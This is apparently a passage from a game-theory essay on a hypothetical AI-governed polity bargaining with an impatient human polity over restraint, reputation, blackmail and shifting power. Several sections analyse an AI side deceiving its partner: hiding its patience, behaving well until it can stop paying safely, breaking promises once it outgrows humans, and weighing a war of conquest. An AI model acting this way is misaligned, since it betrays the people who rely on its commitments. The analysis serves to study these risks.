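Laboratory evidence suggests that people cooperate more when they can respond to each other faster. In *A Continuous Dilemma* (Friedman and Oprea, 2012), students at the University of California, Santa Cruz, played prisoner's dilemmas that lasted 60 seconds each. Some could switch between cooperating and defecting at any moment and saw the other player's switches almost at once. Others could change course only eight times a minute, and a third group chose once for the whole minute. The possible earnings were the same in all three cases. In most versions of the game, the median rate of mutual cooperation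 was about 90% with instant responses, less than half that with eight rounds, and close to zero with a single choice. In later sessions with between two and 60 rounds a minute, cooperation rose almost in a straight line as the rounds got shorter.

These games had a known end, so in theory cooperation should have unravelled from the last second backwards. Friedman and Oprea suggest that it mostly survived because defecting just before the other player gains very little when they can respond within a second, while defecting much too early forfeits most of a minute's cooperation. Waiting to defect is therefore nearly the best choice whatever the other player plans. A treaty with a fixed final date might be less fragile than the standard argument implies if both sides could respond very quickly, though one-minute laboratory games are weak evidence about treaties lasting decades.

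Acting and reporting faster can make cooperation harder when the evidence is ambiguous. *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships* (Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce, 1991) compares the effects of making partners more patient, letting them change their actions more often and reporting results to them sooner. All three are equivalent if each partner can see exactly what the other does. If the evidence is imperfect, more patience still helps, but the other two changes reduce the scope for cooperation when the partners are already patient.

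Waiting for more evidence reduces the risk of punishing an innocent partner. Suppose yearly inspection reports wrongly indicate a breach 10% of the time. A polity that reacted to every bad report would punish an innocent partner at least once in 41% of five-year spans. If it waited for five reports and reacted only if at least three were bad, it would do so in fewer than 1% of those spans. A and H could respond at once to a launch that everyone can see, and gather evidence for a few years before acting on a doubtful report.

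### What a reputation can buy

A might also hope to become known for carrying out its threats. Levine and Fudenberg (1989), in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*, studied a lasting player who faces a series of opponents, each of whom plays once after seeing all earlier play. Suppose the opponents believe there is even a small chance that the lasting player is committed to the action it would most like to promise. If the lasting player is patient enough, it gets nearly as much in every equilibrium as it would by making a binding promise in advance.

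The standard illustration is a chain store that fights its first few rivals to scare off the rest. A's equivalent might be to shoot down unauthorised probes. Suppose each of H's governments lasts one period, gains 1 if its probes get through and loses 1 if A intercepts them. Each government will then launch only if it thinks the chance of interception is below 50%. Suppose also that H initially thinks there is a 1% chance that A's systems are built to intercept every probe.

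*Reputation Effects in Repeated Games* (Wolitzky 2024), a set of lecture notes, explains why such doubts can't last. Whenever a government launches believing that interception is unlikely and A intercepts anyway, the chance that A is committed at least doubles. It starts at 1% and can't exceed 100%, so this can happen at most six times. After that, no government launches. A only has to convince governments that its systems will intercept the next probe, not that they are incapable of backing down.

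Only an extremely patient player would find six periods a small sacrifice. With a δ of 0.95, they carry 26% of the weight in A's average payoff. They also involve six armed confrontations. *Reputation in the Shadow of Exit* (2024) points out that a player may never build a reputation if its opponents' actions can end the game early and for good. If each interception had a 20% chance of starting a war, A would have only a 26% chance of avoiding war in all six.

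A gains nothing from reputation in the restraint game itself if both sides move simultaneously and H's governments ignore the future. If A were known to be committed to restraint, each government would breach and A would get 0. A's best commitment would be to breach, which gives it 1, but it can get that without a reputation.

The situation improves if each government has to choose openly and A can copy its choice within the same period. A reputation for copying would then be worth 3 per period to A. A government would restrain if it saw at least a one-in-three chance that A would restrain in return.

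Building this reputation could be difficult. Levine and Fudenberg warn that their result needs modification when the players don't move simultaneously, because opponents may be unable to tell two strategies apart. A government that expects A to breach regardless will breach, and A will breach in reply. An A that always breached would do the same, so the next government learns nothing about which strategy A is following. The chain store doesn't have this problem, because rivals fail to see its response only when they stay away, which is what it wants. A would need H to try restraint occasionally, perhaps because a launch programme had failed. If governments initially saw a 1% chance that A was committed to copying, A could surprise doubtful ones by answering restraint with restraint at most four times before they began to expect it.

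### A reputation against a party that looks ahead

With a δ of 0.4, H cares somewhat about the future, so A could use rewards as well as threats. *Maintaining a Reputation Against a Long-Lived Opponent* (Celentani, Fudenberg and colleagues, 1996) notes that in a prisoner's dilemma, tit for tat is a better commitment against such an opponent than constant defection.

Even so, it wouldn't produce a pause in the running example. If A always copied H's last move, H would do best to alternate between breaching and restraining. The two would then take turns breaching, starting with H, so one of them would be breaching in every period.

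Looking ahead also makes H harder to convince. Wolitzky gives the example of an opponent who suspects that the patient player will behave well only until the opponent starts to cooperate, and will then turn on him. The opponent can't find out whether he is wrong without cooperating. Schmidt (1992), in *Reputation and Equilibrium Characterization in Repeated Games with Conflicting Interests*, found that the original guarantee carries over to two lasting players only if the patient player's favourite commitment holds the other player down to his guaranteed minimum. The other player then has nothing worse to fear. He might still test the patient player's resolve, but he won't test it for ever because he discounts the future.

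Shooting down probes meets that condition, because a polity whose probes never get through can do no better than stay at home. The restraint game also meets it, but the commitment there is to breach, so Schmidt's result guarantees A only a payoff of 1, which it could have had anyway.

Celentani and colleagues found that noise can solve the problem. If each player sees only an imperfect signal of what the other did, the noise will occasionally trigger each reward and punishment in the patient player's strategy, and the opponent will learn them all. A sufficiently patient player then gets almost as much as it could by publicly committing to a strategy. If the opponent is fairly patient too, this is close to the most anyone could extract while leaving him his guaranteed minimum.

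In the restraint game, that maximum is A's ceiling of 4.33, which leaves H with barely more than it would get from mutual breach. A reputation strong enough to hold H to an agreement would therefore also let A impose one that is very bad for H. Whether A used that power to secure a pause would depend on what A wanted.

Reputations can also wear out. According to Wolitzky, Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson found in 2004 that when observers see actions imperfectly, a player with a good reputation gains by cheating occasionally, and observers eventually learn that it was never committed. Later research found that the reputation lasts if there is a small chance each period that a new type of player has taken over. Frequent upgrades to A's governing system would therefore make its agreements less secure, but they might keep its threats believable, because H could never be sure it was still dealing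 with the system that had been caught bluffing.

### Why patient parties are easier to blackmail

Because A is patient, H can threaten A much more effectively than A can threaten H. Suppose one side threatens the other with a loss of 1 unit in every period, starting with the next. A would give up as much as 19 units now to avoid this, while H would give up only 0.67.

*Evolution of Impatience* (Levine, Modica and colleagues, 2015) illustrates how patience can make a player vulnerable to threats. In its example, one player decides whether to give an opponent an expensive gift, and the opponent decides whether to drown him in burning oil. The threat of burning oil in the future can force a patient player to give the gift. An impatient player doesn't care about that threat, so an opponent who knows this gains nothing by making it.

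In Levine and colleagues' main model, "sheriffs" invest in the means of punishing "farmers", then demand payment. A farmer who refuses suffers later. A sheriff can demand more from a more patient farmer, because that farmer cares more about future harm. Levine and colleagues contrast this with Rubinstein's bargaining model, where patience is a strength because the patient side doesn't mind being paid late.

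The sheriff's patience also matters, because the sheriff has to pay for weapons before collecting anything. If the harm a sheriff can do rises with the square root of its spending, the model's formula gives the demands below, as percentages of what one perfectly patient party could demand from another.

| Who threatens | Who pays | Size of the demand |
|---|---|---|
| A | H | 15% |
| H | A | 36% |
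| A second polity as patient as A | A | 86% |

H could therefore extract more than twice as much from A as A could from H, even though both would spend the same amount on weapons. But the greatest threat to A would be another patient polity, which would invest heavily and also find A an easy target.

These demands assume that the sheriff carries out its threats and knows how patient the farmer is. A could try to hide its patience. An earlier version of the paper, *Evolving to the Impatience Trap* (2011), observes that a patient player can pretend to be impatient, but an impatient one won't pretend to be anything, because building a reputation takes patience. A's designers could also make it refuse all demands backed by threats, and announce that policy publicly. Opening A's code to inspection would make the policy believable, but would also let H find any exceptions.

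### Outwaiting an impatient partner

Frank Ramsey suggested in 1928 that the most patient members of a society would end up owning all its capital. Robert Becker proved a version of this in 1980, in the model mentioned earlier, for households that can't borrow against future wages. A household keeps saving while the return on capital exceeds its discount rate. As the patient households save, capital becomes more plentiful and the return falls until no one else wants to save. A would keep investing until the return fell to about 5.3% per period, while H would stop at 150%.

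Becker's result describes where the economy settles. Mitra and Sorger (2013), in *On Ramsey's conjecture*, proved in a similar model that the economy always reaches that state, and that the most patient household owns everything after a finite time. Impatient households still earn wages, but these might be low in an economy where AI did most of the work.

The outcome isn't inevitable. Bouché and Pakhnin (2025), in *Heterogeneous Patience, Population Growth, and Wealth Accumulation*, found that less patient people can also hold some capital in the long run, and that public debt, a wage tax or a capital subsidy can bring this about. All of these models concern households under one set of property laws, whereas H could tax or block A's investments in H's territory. H's citizens may also save much more than their government's δ of 0.4 would suggest, particularly if the government is impatient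 because it risks losing office.

If A did expect to outgrow H, it might prefer to wait rather than pay. Suppose A paid nothing, accepted mutual breach for a while, and then became strong enough to get 5 in every later period. A would prefer this to paying H 0.4 per period forever if the wait lasted at most 17 periods, or 170 years. A party with H's patience would wait at most one period. But both sides would be settling space during the wait, so a polity that wanted a pause could not get one this way.

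### Promises to a partner that no longer matters

A could also pay H while growing richer, but the payments would then become less secure. A pays because it would lose H's restraint if it stopped. Once A no longer needs that restraint, perhaps because it can easily block H's launches, it has no reason within the restraint game to keep paying.

If both sides knew when A would become able to ignore H, the agreement would unravel from the outset, like any agreement with a known final date. An uncertain date does less damage. Suppose there is some chance of this happening in each period, and what happens afterwards doesn't depend on who kept the agreement. Both sides then discount the future more heavily. If the chance is 20%, H's effective δ falls to 0.32 and A's to 0.76. H needs 0.72 per period in arrears instead of 0.4, and the most A will pay falls from 1.8 to 1.04. If the chance is above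 about 26% per period, no payment satisfies both. The agreement would therefore survive a slow rise in A's power, but fail if H expected A to reach that point within a decade or two.

### When the balance of power shifts

The political scientist James Fearon pointed out in 1995 that because war is costly, both sides would usually prefer some settlement to fighting. He gave several reasons they might not reach one. One is that a side that is growing stronger can't credibly promise not to exploit its strength later, so the other side may attack while it still has a chance. Robert Powell argued in 2006 that this problem is especially severe when power shifts greatly and quickly. The rising side can hand over only what it has now, which may be less than the declining side expects to lose.

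Neither of them was writing about sides with unequal patience, but their reasoning suggests that an impatient power is less likely to start such a war. Suppose A and H divide a prize worth 1 per period. H would have a 60% chance of winning a war today, but only a 10% chance from next period on. The winner takes the whole prize for ever, and war destroys a fifth of its value. Attacking now is therefore worth an average of 0.48 per period to H. If A gives H three-quarters of the prize this period, H will be just as well off keeping the peace, even if it later gets only what it could expect from fighting then.

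If the declining side were as patient as A, offering it the whole of this period's prize wouldn't prevent an attack. Peace would be worth only about 0.13 to it, because almost everything it cares about lies in the periods when it will be weak. In this example, it would attack if its δ were above about 0.57. A rising AI-governed polity might therefore have less to fear from H than from a patient rival, and H would have most to fear from A if A expected to lose its lead.

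### The price of a permanent solution

A could also be tempted to attack while it was ahead, to stop paying. Bargaining might set the payment at 0.47 per period. Ending it permanently would then be worth 9.4 units to A, but only 0.94 to a party that owed the same amount and had a δ of 0.5. A war that was sure to succeed and cost the attacker 5 units would therefore benefit A but leave the other party worse off. The same calculation makes peaceful investments attractive to A, such as building a satellite network or buying H's launchers, and these don't carry the risk of losing a war.

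That risk is considerable. Under the agreement, A gets 2.53 per period after paying H. Suppose victory would give it 3, the benefits of restraint without the payments, and defeat would leave it with 0 for ever. A would need an 84% chance of winning even if the war cost nothing, and a 93% chance if it cost 5 units. If the war cost more than 9.4, even certain victory would not justify it. Patience makes the cost of fighting matter less, but it doesn't reduce the 84%, because a patient party cares as much about a permanent defeat as about a permanent victory.

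An A that wanted to settle space alone would be more dangerous. If victory were worth 5 per period, A would need only a 51% chance of winning to justify a war that caused no losses. So H should worry more about whether A wants the pause than about how patient A is.

Other polities would notice if A attacked H. If A had the same agreement with another polity like H, that agreement would be worth 30.6 units more to A than mutual breach. If the attack ended that agreement, A would lose over three times as much as it saved by no longer paying H. A polity that feared attack would also refuse to sell its launchers, or anything else that might help it fight back, closing off some of A's cheapest options.

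These figures leave out the people a war would kill. An AI system that valued the welfare of H's citizens as much as that of its own citizens would weigh those deaths against the gain, and could hardly justify a war to save 0.47 per period. One that cared only about its own polity's future might leave them out, as the restraint game does.

### Would a stronger AI keep its word?

Some writers think humans should never rely on a promise from an AI system that will become much more powerful than they are. *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, considers an AI system that doesn't care what humans want but is still weak enough for them to shut down. The system offers humans a share of the universe's resources in return for letting it grow. Yudkowsky and Soares expect it to break the deal once it becomes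 a superintelligence, because nobody could then punish it.

They also don't expect anything like honour to make the AI-governed polity keep its word. They see no reason why training an AI system would produce the dislike of cheating that humans probably evolved from dealing with the same people repeatedly. Even among humans, that dislike often fails to prevent cheating when one side is much stronger. European colonists, for example, broke treaties with Native American nations once those nations could no longer resist.

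Yudkowsky and Soares accept that weaker AI systems may keep their promises, especially if developers train them to behave honourably. But they don't think a weaker system can bind the more capable one it becomes, much as few adults feel obliged to keep promises they made at age four. Even if a system could bind its successor, humans would have no way to tell a real commitment from a lie or an honest mistake.

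They think two superintelligences might manage better, because each could examine how the other makes decisions. Their institute, MIRI, wrote a program called FairBot, which cooperates with another program only if it can prove that the other will cooperate with it. The researchers proved that any two versions of FairBot cooperate, even if they are written in different programming languages. This works in a prisoner's dilemma played only once, so it doesn't depend on patience. Two AI-governed polities might therefore be able to restrain each other whatever their discount factors, but H couldn't read A's code well enough to do this and would have to rely on payments and punishments.

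A stronger AI party would not necessarily cheat. The argument that it would assumes a system that doesn't care about humans and no longer has anything to fear. An AI-governed polity might have been designed to care about people everywhere, and would then want H's citizens to have the money anyway. It might also need the trust of powerful neighbours. Keeping an old promise could also become very cheap. If A's income grew from 3 units per period to 300, a payment of 0.4 would take about 0.13% of it, and A might pay that much simply to avoid a small remaining risk of retaliation.

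But H would have to know that one of these reasons applied, which is hard to verify. An AI system that intended to stop paying would have a strong incentive to behave well until it could stop safely, so a long record of prompt payments would be weak evidence. A system with no reason to keep paying would also gain by stopping, even if the payments were small. The sceptics seem right that H shouldn't give up anything it can't recover in exchange for benefits that would arrive only after A had outgrown it. Their case is much weaker against payment in arrears while A still needs H's restraint, because H then risks only one period's payment at a time.

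H's government might not worry much about what came later, because with a δ of 0.4 it values payments that stop after 50 years 99% as much as payments that never stop. If A stopped paying despite its promise, the people living in H at that time would bear the loss.
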